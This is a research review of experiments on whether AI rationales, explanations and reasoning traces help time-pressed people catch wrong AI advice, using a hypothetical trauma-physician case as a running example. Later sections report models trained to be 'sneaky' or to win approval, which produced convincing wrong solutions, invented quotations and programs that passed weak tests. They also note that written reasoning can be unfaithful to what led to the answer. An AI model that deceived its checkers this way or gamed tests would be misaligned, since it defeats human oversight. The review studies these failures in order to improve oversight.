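A language model can write a fluent rationale for almost any recommendation. The most informative test of such rationales took place at MIT Solve, which runs yearly contests for ventures with a social purpose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners to judge 48 real proposals to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The screeners used a standard rubric to decide whether each proposal was good enough to advance. Some criteria were objective (answerable from facts), and others depended on personal judgment.

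Lane and colleagues randomly assigned each of 228 screeners to two of three conditions. Screeners either worked without AI, saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. They made 3,002 decisions in total, or about 13 each. Because the recommendations were the same in both AI conditions, any difference between those conditions should come from the rationale.

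The 2024 version of the paper focuses on whether people followed the advice. Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than screeners without it. Adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation on objective criteria, but they followed it 12 points more often on subjective ones. This may be because people can look up whether a proposal meets a factual requirement but have nothing to check an opinion against.

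Experts were as susceptible as community screeners. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the "experts" were MIT Solve employees, sponsors and reviewers, who knew the contest but not necessarily much about the medical or technical claims in a proposal.

The researchers also tracked mouse activity as a rough measure of how closely screeners examined the advice. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on an objective criterion, more active screeners were more likely to override it, especially if they were given a rationale. When the criterion was subjective, they were more likely to agree with GPT-4, especially without a rationale. The first finding suggests that a rationale can help people check a factual claim, but people who already disagreed may have used the mouse more because they were looking for support for their view.

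Later versions compared the decisions with those of independent experts. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported that screeners with either kind of AI help did better than those without it. The rationale increased compliance but did not improve quality any further. They also found signs that the rationale led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

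The latest version is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with a rationale. Screeners who saw a rationale were particularly likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, and they rejected substantially more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced. They also correctly overrode wrong advice less often. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary on a consultancy's website, adds that they advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected.

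An invented example shows why it helps to count wrongly advanced and wrongly rejected proposals separately. Suppose screeners who see only a recommendation judge 100 proposals, wrongly advancing 18 and wrongly rejecting 8. With a rationale that makes them stricter, they might wrongly advance 11 and wrongly reject 15. They make 26 errors either way, but with the rationale they reject nearly twice as many good proposals.

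Okoone also reports that screeners without AI agreed with GPT-4's hidden recommendation 54% of the time, compared with about 75% in both AI conditions. If those figures are right, most of the increase came from showing a recommendation, with or without a rationale. The rationale seems to have affected which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed.

The researchers attribute the effect on rejections partly to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting a weak-looking proposal is also easy to defend, since nobody sees how it would have turned out. The effect on transfusion decisions is hard to predict. Withholding blood is in one sense the cautious choice, but a physician may find it much harder to defend if the child bleeds to death.

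The experiment measured accuracy by agreement with four experts, whose opinions about early-stage ventures may be wrong. It also used GPT-4, which is an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes but write more convincing rationales for those it made, and the experiment can't show which change would matter more. Its abstracts don't report how long people took, although the trial's entry at the Innovation Growth Lab lists time efficiency among the outcomes.

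### Reading the explanation instead of the case

According to Wright, the researchers concluded that the persuasive text had replaced independent checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study of a different task, gives some support to this idea. It tested a system that suggested changes to nurses' shift plans, with and without explanations. Participants liked the explanations, and four of them said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted about as many suggestions either way, and were no more confident in their decisions when they had explanations.

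The explanations did draw participants' attention away from the shift plan, which contained the information they needed to check the suggestion. Unlike the screeners at MIT Solve, participants did not become more compliant, so looking away from the evidence doesn't always lead to acceptance, though it does make errors harder to catch.

This matters most when the person can see something the system can't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "unique human knowledge" for private, tacit or local information that an AI system cannot observe or reliably infer. The adult cuff on the girl's arm is an example. Even an accurate rationale makes the physician less likely to notice the cuff if it keeps her looking at the display.

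### Longer and more fluent text

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people's estimates became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

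The participants judged confidence rather than deciding whether to act, so the experiment doesn't directly measure overreliance. But it is evidence against adding detail to a rationale to make people more careful.

Fluent text can also improve understanding without changing decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes work by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn technical explanations into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the technical explanations alone in 93% of cases for one type of explanation and 90% for another. For explanations based on the importance of each input, the stories also greatly improved people's understanding of how the model reached its output. But that understanding did not affect whether they agreed with the model, which a designer who tested only comprehension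 would have missed.

The danger is greatest when a system gives false reasons. Danry and colleagues (2025) showed people news headlines that a large language model labelled as true or false, sometimes with an explanation. Deceptive explanations led people to change their beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A wrong label with a deceptive explanation also misled people more than a wrong label alone. People found an explanation less credible when its reasons did not logically support the label.

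That last finding shows that readers have a reasonable chance of noticing when a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons, because both are on the page. They are much less likely to notice that a well-argued reason is untrue. For example, "Low pressure after a blow to the abdomen suggests internal bleeding" is logical, but the pressure measurement is wrong.

### Making people decide first

If people accept explanations without thinking about them, a better explanation may not help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, instead tried to change how people used the advice. They borrowed an idea from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick, intuitive judgment so that the person has to think. Participants chose which ingredient to replace to make a meal healthier, with help from a simulated AI.

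The researchers tested three designs. One made people decide before they saw the recommendation, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Researchers already asked people to decide before seeing advice to measure the advice's influence. Buçinca and colleagues used the same order as a protection against bad advice. It takes longer because people must first make a whole decision unaided. A forced wait also adds time, and people may not use it to think about the case.

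Showing the advice or rationale on request takes less time, but people may not ask for it when it would help. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When their bonus depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. Participants avoided the explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics.

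Chan's second experiment is more relevant to a trauma team than the finding about lenders who would rather not know about discrimination. Participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and would have improved their accuracy. Similarly, a physician who feels sure of what she can see might not open an explanation, even though combining the two would show her that something is wrong.

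### Showing alternatives

An explanation can compare the recommendation with something else the person might have chosen. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) predicted what a person was likely to choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. People who saw these explanations later made better decisions on their own than people who had seen ordinary, one-sided explanations. They lost no accuracy while they had the AI's help.

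This is good evidence for using the format to teach, but improving someone's later skill is different from helping them catch the error in front of them. The format also depends on a good prediction of what the person thinks. If the physician is worried about the cuff and the display explains why the girl's fast pulse isn't due to pain, the comparison takes up the physician's time without addressing her doubt.

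A related format, the counterfactual explanation (for example, "At 82 or above, observe"), describes what would have to change for the system to give a different output. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* found that counterfactuals improved task performance but did poorly on satisfaction and simplicity. People were most satisfied with rule-based explanations and found them easiest to understand. A hospital that chose a display based on staff preference could therefore reject the one that helped staff most.

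Another approach is to give the arguments for both sides. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, asked online workers to judge whether factual claims were true. Some read explanations from a language model, and others read passages found by a search system. Those who read the explanations were faster and had similar accuracy overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. When the researchers showed one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, overreliance fell. Overall accuracy was still no better than with the passages, and people had to read two explanations instead of one.

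Two-sided explanations protect people from a single persuasive argument, but they also remove a useful clue. If the model is usually right, its one-sided explanation is a fairly good guide to the answer. A reader given equally fluent arguments for both answers has to choose without that guide. The format is most useful to people who can recognise the better argument, which a trainee may not be able to do.

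Users may also dislike having to choose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared three ways of advising physicians on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection: a recommended treatment, several options to consider, or options to avoid. Of the 158 physicians who left written comments, six expressed confusion or discomfort at seeing differing options, five of them in the group given options to consider. Twenty-three said they would rather see what to do than what to avoid.

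Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a case or re-evaluate it. Five of them had been shown a recommended treatment, so a single clear recommendation can also prompt reflection, perhaps because it gives the physician something specific to disagree with. These comments describe how people felt about the displays, so they can't establish which display led to better treatment.

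### Questions and sources

A system can also ask a question instead of stating a reason. Danry and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had people judge whether the reasons in short statements supported the conclusions. People who saw the AI's explanation as a question were better at spotting bad logic than those who saw it as a statement. Having to answer takes some effort but makes it harder to agree without thinking.

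A question seems well suited to the girl's case. The physician can read "Is the cuff the right size for this child?" in about two seconds and answer it at a glance. But somebody has to know to ask it. If the system had detected the wrong cuff, it could have withheld the recommendation. Otherwise, it could only have asked a general question, such as whether the reading looks plausible, and staff who see the same question for every patient will probably stop answering it properly. Danry and colleagues tested faulty arguments, where everything needed to find the error was already on the screen.

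Sources give people something to check outside the explanation. In a 2025 experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues linked cited sources to less overreliance. They also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A designer who edits a rationale to read smoothly might therefore remove the clearest sign that something is wrong.

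A link to a medical article would not be much use as a source for a bedside decision. It might support the rule that low blood pressure after an injury suggests bleeding, but it couldn't show whether the pressure was really low. The original reading, with its time and cuff size, would be more useful. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest giving people information that fits how they already make the decision, instead of details about how the model works.

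### The formats compared

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the rows below are not a ranking. Few compared how long people needed with different formats, and the last column combines measured times with what each format requires people to do.

| Format | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | Fewer people accepted it in easy cases but not in hard ones, according to Zhang and colleagues | Matschak and colleagues found no clear gain | Quick to scan; people spent at most 33 seconds on each biography and about 68 on each car |
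| Written rationale | MIT Solve screeners accepted more wrong rejections; Mishra and colleagues found no clear change | People accepted more of it in the used-car experiment | Rises with every sentence |
| Longer explanation | People became more confident in it | People became more confident in it | Longer to read, with no gain in accuracy |
| Comparison with the person's likely choice | Tests showed better later skill, not better error-catching | No loss of accuracy | Needs a prediction of what the person thinks |
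| Counterfactual | Better task performance overall in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* | Included in the same overall result | Short, but users found it less simple |
| Arguments for both sides | Less overreliance than with one-sided explanations | Overall accuracy no better than with search results | Two texts to read and weigh |
| Question instead of a statement | People spotted more bad logic | No separate result | Short to read, but the person must work out the answer |
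| Sources | Less overreliance | Uncertain | Depends on whether people open and read them |
| Decision-first order | Less overreliance | People may keep a wrong first answer | A full unaided decision before the advice appears |

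## Reading studies: whether people can follow a language model's reasoning

Most of those experiments used short explanations. A reasoning trace is much longer, and readers benefit from any doubts in it only if they can follow it well enough to find them.

Researchers have studied this mostly with puzzles, school mathematics and reading questions. None of their experiments included a group that saw only the answer, so the results show which kinds of reasoning people handle better, but not whether seeing the reasoning helps people judge the answer.

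### Raw traces are hard to follow

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares four kinds of reasoning about which events overlapped in time. The first is the raw traces of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model whose full reasoning users can read. For the second and third, another model, GPT-4o-mini, condensed each trace to under 100 words or wrote an explanation of the answer afterwards. The fourth is a correct chain of steps that a program built from the relevant facts.

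One study recruited 100 people online. Each group of 25 saw one kind of reasoning for the same five questions and rated how easy it was to follow and how much mental effort it took.

| Readers' rating | Raw R1 trace | Summary | Explanation written afterwards | Program's correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step (higher is better) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Reasoning fitted the given facts (higher is better) | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
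| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Readers found the raw traces hardest on every measure. The paper reports significance tests only for comparing the raw traces with the program's steps, and every difference was significant.

These ratings measure how the reasoning felt to read, and nobody had to find a mistake. A summary may feel easier partly because it leaves out the confusing parts. GPT-4o-mini was told to highlight "key events and outcomes", and a summary written that way could easily omit a doubt raised and then dropped in the original reasoning, such as one about the injured girl's blood-pressure reading.

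Bhambri and colleagues also used the four kinds of reasoning to train four small language models. Raw R1 traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's correct steps, which readers rated highest, were among the least useful for training. Developers who want accurate models therefore have a reason to keep the kind of trace that people find hardest to read. Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces to improve models and producing separate explanations for people. These explanations would be easier to read, but they may not report what led to the answer.

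### What makes a trace hard to check

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models to find out what goes wrong when people inspect a trace. They showed the participants a trace that contained errors and asked them to understand it, identify the wrong steps and explain what had caused the errors.

Participants said the trace was too long, repetitive, and lacked a summary. Several couldn't connect conclusions to their premises once the model started correcting itself or exploring other approaches. One complained of abrupt jumps between steps. Participants also had few ways to check a claim beyond searching the web or relying on what they already knew. Nine participants are too few to tell how common each problem is, but they used such models a lot, and less experienced readers would probably struggle more.

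The complaint about length is easy to believe. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model whose traces on mathematics questions averaged over 15,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A trace of that length would take roughly three-quarters of an hour to read at normal speed.

People often skim long texts, and participants in the survey skimmed for different things. Some looked for the model's initial plan, some for its main assumptions or results, and one for repeated passages, which might mean the model was having difficulty. A reader using any of these strategies can miss an error elsewhere in the text.

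One example is a trace that Chen and colleagues used in a later test. The question was how many at-bats a certain New York Yankees player had in the 1977 baseball season. Early in the trace, DeepSeek R1 gave some statistics and wrote that it wasn't sure of them. It later repeated them as established facts without any new evidence. Someone who read only the end of the trace would have seen a confident answer and no sign that it rested on a guess. The model also started collecting facts about another player but stopped without making the comparison that the question required.

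### Displays that reorganise the trace

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag to do some of the checking for the reader. It splits a reasoning trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws lines from them to the later steps they affect.

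The researchers tested the error detection on 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences labelled by human annotators. ReasonDiag found 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Asking GPT-5 directly whether each sentence was wrong found fewer of the errors (66%), but its flags were more often correct (43%).

At those rates, if a trace contained ten errors, ReasonDiag would find eight and raise about 18 false alarms. A reader who needed ten seconds to judge each flag would take over four minutes to check all 26. Chen and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed errors because a missed error forces the reader to search the whole trace. That makes sense for someone with time to investigate an answer, but a person with thirty seconds could check only three flags, and on average only one of those would be a real error.

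Sixteen people then used the tool on two traces in sessions of about 50 minutes. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.25 on average for helping them locate errors and 6.00 for helping them judge whether the reasoning was correct. One complained that dense crossing lines made it impossible to see which steps were connected. The paper says the tool works better than plain text, but it describes no comparison group and doesn't report how many errors participants found, so the ratings show only that people liked the tool.

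Felder and colleagues compared two displays from their system, ReTrace, with the raw text of a model's reasoning. ReTrace divides the reasoning into up to four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. Each phase has a short summary linked to the original text. One display arranges the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline. Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem for each format and no time limit.

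| Result | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy (median, 0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Identified the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged the final answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

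Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the new displays, and participants reported significantly less workload with the blocks. But the evidence that they understood the reasoning better is weak. They were much better at estimating how much of the trace was checking when they used a display that showed that figure. The paper doesn't report the difference in summary quality as statistically significant, and the timeline seemed to make it harder to identify where the model became confident.

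The displays didn't help people judge the answers either, though there was little room for improvement. One problem asked how many clips a girl sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second. Participants also took about as long with the displays as with the raw text. Felder and colleagues suggest that participants may have spent time exploring an unfamiliar tool, or that the clicking cancelled out the time saved on reading.

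Most participants said that understanding the reasoning made them more confident, but some trusted the model less when they saw it check itself repeatedly. Participants gave the reasoning a median score of 5 out of 5 for logical soundness with the blocks and 4 with the raw text. The reasoning for each problem was the same in every format, so the difference came from the presentation, unless it was due to chance.

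ReTrace showed people how repetitive traces can be. Checking made up 65% of the steps in the clips problem and 88% in a question about a medieval war. Some participants noticed that the model had already solved the problem by the end of the second phase. Hiding everything after that would save a hurried reader time, but it would also hide the checking phase, where a model would be most likely to question the girl's blood-pressure reading.

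### Following the reasoning and finding the error

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether making a model's reasoning easier to follow helps people find mistakes in it. Schröppel had a language model write its solution as separate steps, each containing all the information needed to check it. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it relied on. If they found a mistake, they could describe it, and the model would redo the solution from that point.

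Llama 3.3, an openly available model, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and 80 people recruited online each checked four of them. Two were right and two were wrong. Of the 80 people, 37 saw the new format and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The paper mentions no time limit.

| Result | New format | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
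| Solutions correctly judged right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
| Participants who recognised at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

People rated the new format as significantly easier and more useful, but they judged the solutions slightly less accurately, though not significantly so. Guessing would have been right half the time. The last row comes from the number of people Schröppel could include when measuring how often feedback led to a correct answer, which was limited to those who had recognised a mistake. Nearly two-thirds of the people with the new format missed both wrong solutions. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the format helped.

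Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer structure. The model's output was about three times as long as ordinary reasoning because each step repeated its context. Some of that output was formatting code that readers never saw, but the reasoning itself was also wordier. Even if readers can check each step faster, they can still take longer overall if the format adds enough text.

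Another, more basic reason easier reading might not help is that a reader can follow a step without testing whether it is true. Following a step only requires seeing how it connects to the one before, while finding an error requires redoing a calculation or looking at something outside the text. A clear layout makes the connections easier to see, but readers who find each step easy to follow may feel less need to test it.

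### Measuring legibility without people

Hiring people to read reasoning traces is expensive, and developers produce far more traces than people could read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* therefore used automatic measures to compare 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests.

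Three of the measures are of excess. Length is the number of tokens or steps. Redundancy is the share of steps that closely resemble an earlier one, according to a program that compares their meanings. Backtracking is the number of steps where the reasoning reverses or changes strategy, as counted by another language model. These measures correspond fairly well to what readers in the survey complained about, but they don't distinguish a good short trace from one that contains no reasoning. As the paper points out, a trace consisting only of "the answer is 5" would get a perfect score.

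The researchers therefore added a fourth measure, transfer utility, which tests whether a weaker model can use the reasoning. They give the weaker model the first 2% of a correct trace, then the first 4%, and so on up to 100%, and ask it to finish the problem each time. The score is the weaker model's average accuracy across all these lengths.

Suppose, with invented numbers and only four points, that the weaker model gets 40%, 55%, 70% and 95% of problems right after seeing one-quarter, half, three-quarters and all of a trace. The score is the average, 65%. Another model's traces skip the intermediate work and give the answer at the end, so the weaker model gets 30%, 30%, 30% and 95%, for a score of about 46%. Both sets of traces lead to the same answers, but the first helps the weaker model along the way. A separate score measures how evenly that help is spread, because a trace that gives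 the answer in its first line could also have a high average.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but came eleventh out of 12 on transfer utility. Across all the models, more accurate ones tended to score slightly lower on transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and came first on transfer utility, although its traces were among the longest.

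The researchers also tested whether traces from models with higher transfer scores were easier to check. They asked small models to judge whether traces were right, including some in which another model had planted an error and carried it through to the conclusion. On mathematics, the small models' warnings were much more reliable for traces from high-scoring models. On law-school puzzles with planted errors, the warnings were also more reliable, but the small models didn't catch a larger share of the errors. On graduate-level science, transfer scores didn't predict how easy traces were to check once the researchers accounted for length. They think this is because checking a scientific claim requires facts that aren't in the trace.

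The paper accepts that legibility for people may differ from legibility for small models, and there is reason to expect a large difference. Longer traces tended to have higher transfer scores, but length was one of the main reasons human readers struggled. DeepSeek R1 came third out of 12 models on transfer utility, yet the readers recruited by Bhambri and colleagues rated its traces the worst of the four kinds they tested. These results are compatible, because the first compares R1 with other models and the second compares its traces with rewritten versions. Still, a designer who chose a model by its transfer score could end up with one whose traces people hate reading. A small model processes the whole trace, but a physician who is tired or watching a patient might read the first few lines and skip to the end, and none of these measures tests whether that would be enough.

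### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Developers can also train a model to write more legible solutions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a large model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, began to include several methods for each problem and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People hired to check the solutions had 45 seconds for each one, and they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the heavily trained model as on those from less trained versions.

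The researchers then trained the large model, called the prover, alongside a much smaller one, called the verifier. The aim was for the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions and reject any wrong solution that an equally capable model might write to fool it. Training went in rounds:

1. The researchers divided the problems into two halves, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones.
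2. They trained the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. In the first round, it learned from solutions by the untrained prover.
3. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.
4. They stopped the round when the sneaky solutions were as convincing as the helpful ones. They then added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material and started the next round with fresh copies of both models.

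The prover's reward depended on how convincing a solution was compared with others for the same problem. *V*′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. If *V*′ is above zero, the prover earns +*V*′ when the solution suits its role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −*V*′ when it doesn't. If *V*′ is zero or below, the prover earns −1 either way. For example, suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions that score 3, 1, 0 and −2, for an average of 0.5. The prover earns 2.5 for the first if it is correct and −0.5 for the second if it is wrong. It earns −1 for each of the other two, even if they are correct, because they were less convincing than average. This reward worked better than one that put correctness first.

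By the end, the helpful prover was considerably more accurate than at the start, and people could check its solutions within the 45 seconds about as well as they could check the original model's. The prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the paper calls a "legibility tax". People's checking became faster and more accurate over the rounds, even though the training used no human judgments. This is the best evidence that training can make a model's reasoning easier for hurried people to check.

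As training went on, however, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and people got worse at spotting them. The verifier became harder to fool because it learned from earlier tricks, but people had no such training. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed. The test was also harsh, since the sneaky prover was trying to deceive. But a physician mainly needs protection from wrong recommendations, and the study didn't show that training made wrong answers easier to catch.

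The method also needs problems with known answers, so that researchers know which solutions to reward. School mathematics has many. For transfusion decisions, experts would have to review thousands of cases and might disagree. A verifier that reads only the written solution can detect faulty reasoning but not a faulty measurement.

### Training a model to win approval

This training requires problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers only to convince the verifier, with no reward for being correct. In the early rounds, provers trained with a small verifier learned to get high scores while answering fewer than 20% of the problems correctly.

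Something similar can happen with human judges. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then reward the first model for answers that the second rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affected people's ability to spot wrong answers.

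In one task, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right. They could see the story, the model's answer and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct and could run their own tests on it. They weren't told whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

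| Task and source of the reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, rewarded by a predictor of judgments on similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, rewarded by a predictor of general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

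Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. In the first row, people did worse than chance after the models were trained. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented quotations and consistent but untrue arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that the students wrote.

The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a person reading at normal speed could get through only about a fifth of one in the three minutes allowed. People therefore had little chance of catching an invented quotation and had to rely heavily on the argument, much as a physician with thirty seconds has to rely on the display.

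These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than the paper's title suggests. Researchers who later re-ran the code for the story questions found that it had cut the stories to about 480 tokens during training, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The model that awarded the rewards received none of the story text. When the researchers fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward. They didn't repeat the human part of the study. The original team replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that hurried people can't check a long text either.

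So the experiment suggests that a model lacking the facts can learn to sound right anyway, and that time-limited readers then accept more of its mistakes. It is weaker evidence that training on approval normally produces misleading models. A transfusion system with no information about the cuff is also missing a fact. If its developers train it on whether physicians like its rationales, it could learn to argue more persuasively for the same wrong recommendation.

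### Readable reasoning can still be unfaithful

Even a trace that is easy to read and contains no visible mistake may omit what led to the answer. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether someone can check the solution, regardless of how the model reasoned. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the traces they display match the model's internal process. Readers in the study by Bhambri and colleagues rated "faithfulness" by judging whether the reasoning had gaps and fitted the given facts, which doesn't show what led to the answer. Their paper also cites 2025 research that found models' step-by-step reasoning is not always faithful in ordinary use. In addition, companies often show users of commercial models only a summary of the trace, which can leave out something the trace included.

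## Laboratory experiments with a deadline

Everyone who checked solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment had 45 seconds, so the experiment can't show how the time limit affected them. To measure that, researchers have to give some people more time than others. They also have to withhold the explanation from some of the people in a hurry if they want to know whether it still helps them. Several laboratory experiments have varied the time limit, but very few have also varied whether people got an explanation.

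### Sick aliens and two timers

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of observed symptoms and its own set of rules. Some rules led from symptoms to a medicine, and others to an intermediate symptom that could then count towards a medicine. The best medicine accounted for the most observed symptoms without requiring any that the alien lacked. It earned one point, an acceptable but inferior medicine earned half a point, and a wrong one nothing.

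One alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. A simulated AI recommended tranquilizers and gave low blood pressure as the reason. Low blood pressure was not among the observed symptoms, but one rule derived it from brain fog. Another rule prescribed tranquilizers for an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. The explanation gave one intermediate step in the reasoning, which a reader could confirm by finding those two rules.

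That check shows only that tranquilizers are acceptable. To learn whether they are the best choice, the reader has to compare them with the other medicines. Vitamins were also acceptable for this alien but accounted for three observed symptoms instead of four. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers counted it as overreliance whenever someone gave the AI's answer and it wasn't the best. A quick check would therefore seem to confirm half of the advice that people should have rejected.

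Participants under time pressure saw two timers. One counted down the whole session, in which they had to treat as many aliens as they could. The other suggested 60 seconds for each alien, though participants could take longer. It turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, then ran into negative numbers. With decision-first advice, the second timer gave them another 20 seconds to reconsider their first answer. This is more like working through a queue than meeting a hard deadline, because a slow answer only leaves less time for the remaining aliens.

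In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with the timers or without them.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy, without → with timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice-first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Decision-first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Random mix of the three | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

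Without timers, the three kinds of AI help didn't differ significantly on any measure. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster than the other two groups and overrelied on it more, but accuracy didn't differ significantly. People without any help lost 15 points of accuracy under time pressure, so the AI prevented most of the loss that hurrying caused.

Swaroop and colleagues conclude that advice-first offers the better trade between accuracy and time when people are in a hurry. Whether it suits a hospital depends on how the hospital weighs patients treated against errors. At the average speeds in the table, someone with timers would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn roughly 22 points with advice-first, compared with about 22 aliens and 17 points with decision-first. But they would also accept more inferior or wrong recommendations with advice-first, about seven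 compared with about four. For a nurse with a full waiting room, the extra patients may be worth those errors. The physician treating the injured girl has only one patient, so finishing sooner helps only if the girl is getting worse.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers did not find the rise in overreliance. In it, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. When the advice came first, overreliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.13). The design may have hidden the effect, because people who had worked with the timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. The researchers therefore gave each person only one condition in the second experiment. The continued speed also suggests that habits learned in a rush can carry over to decisions for which there is plenty of time.

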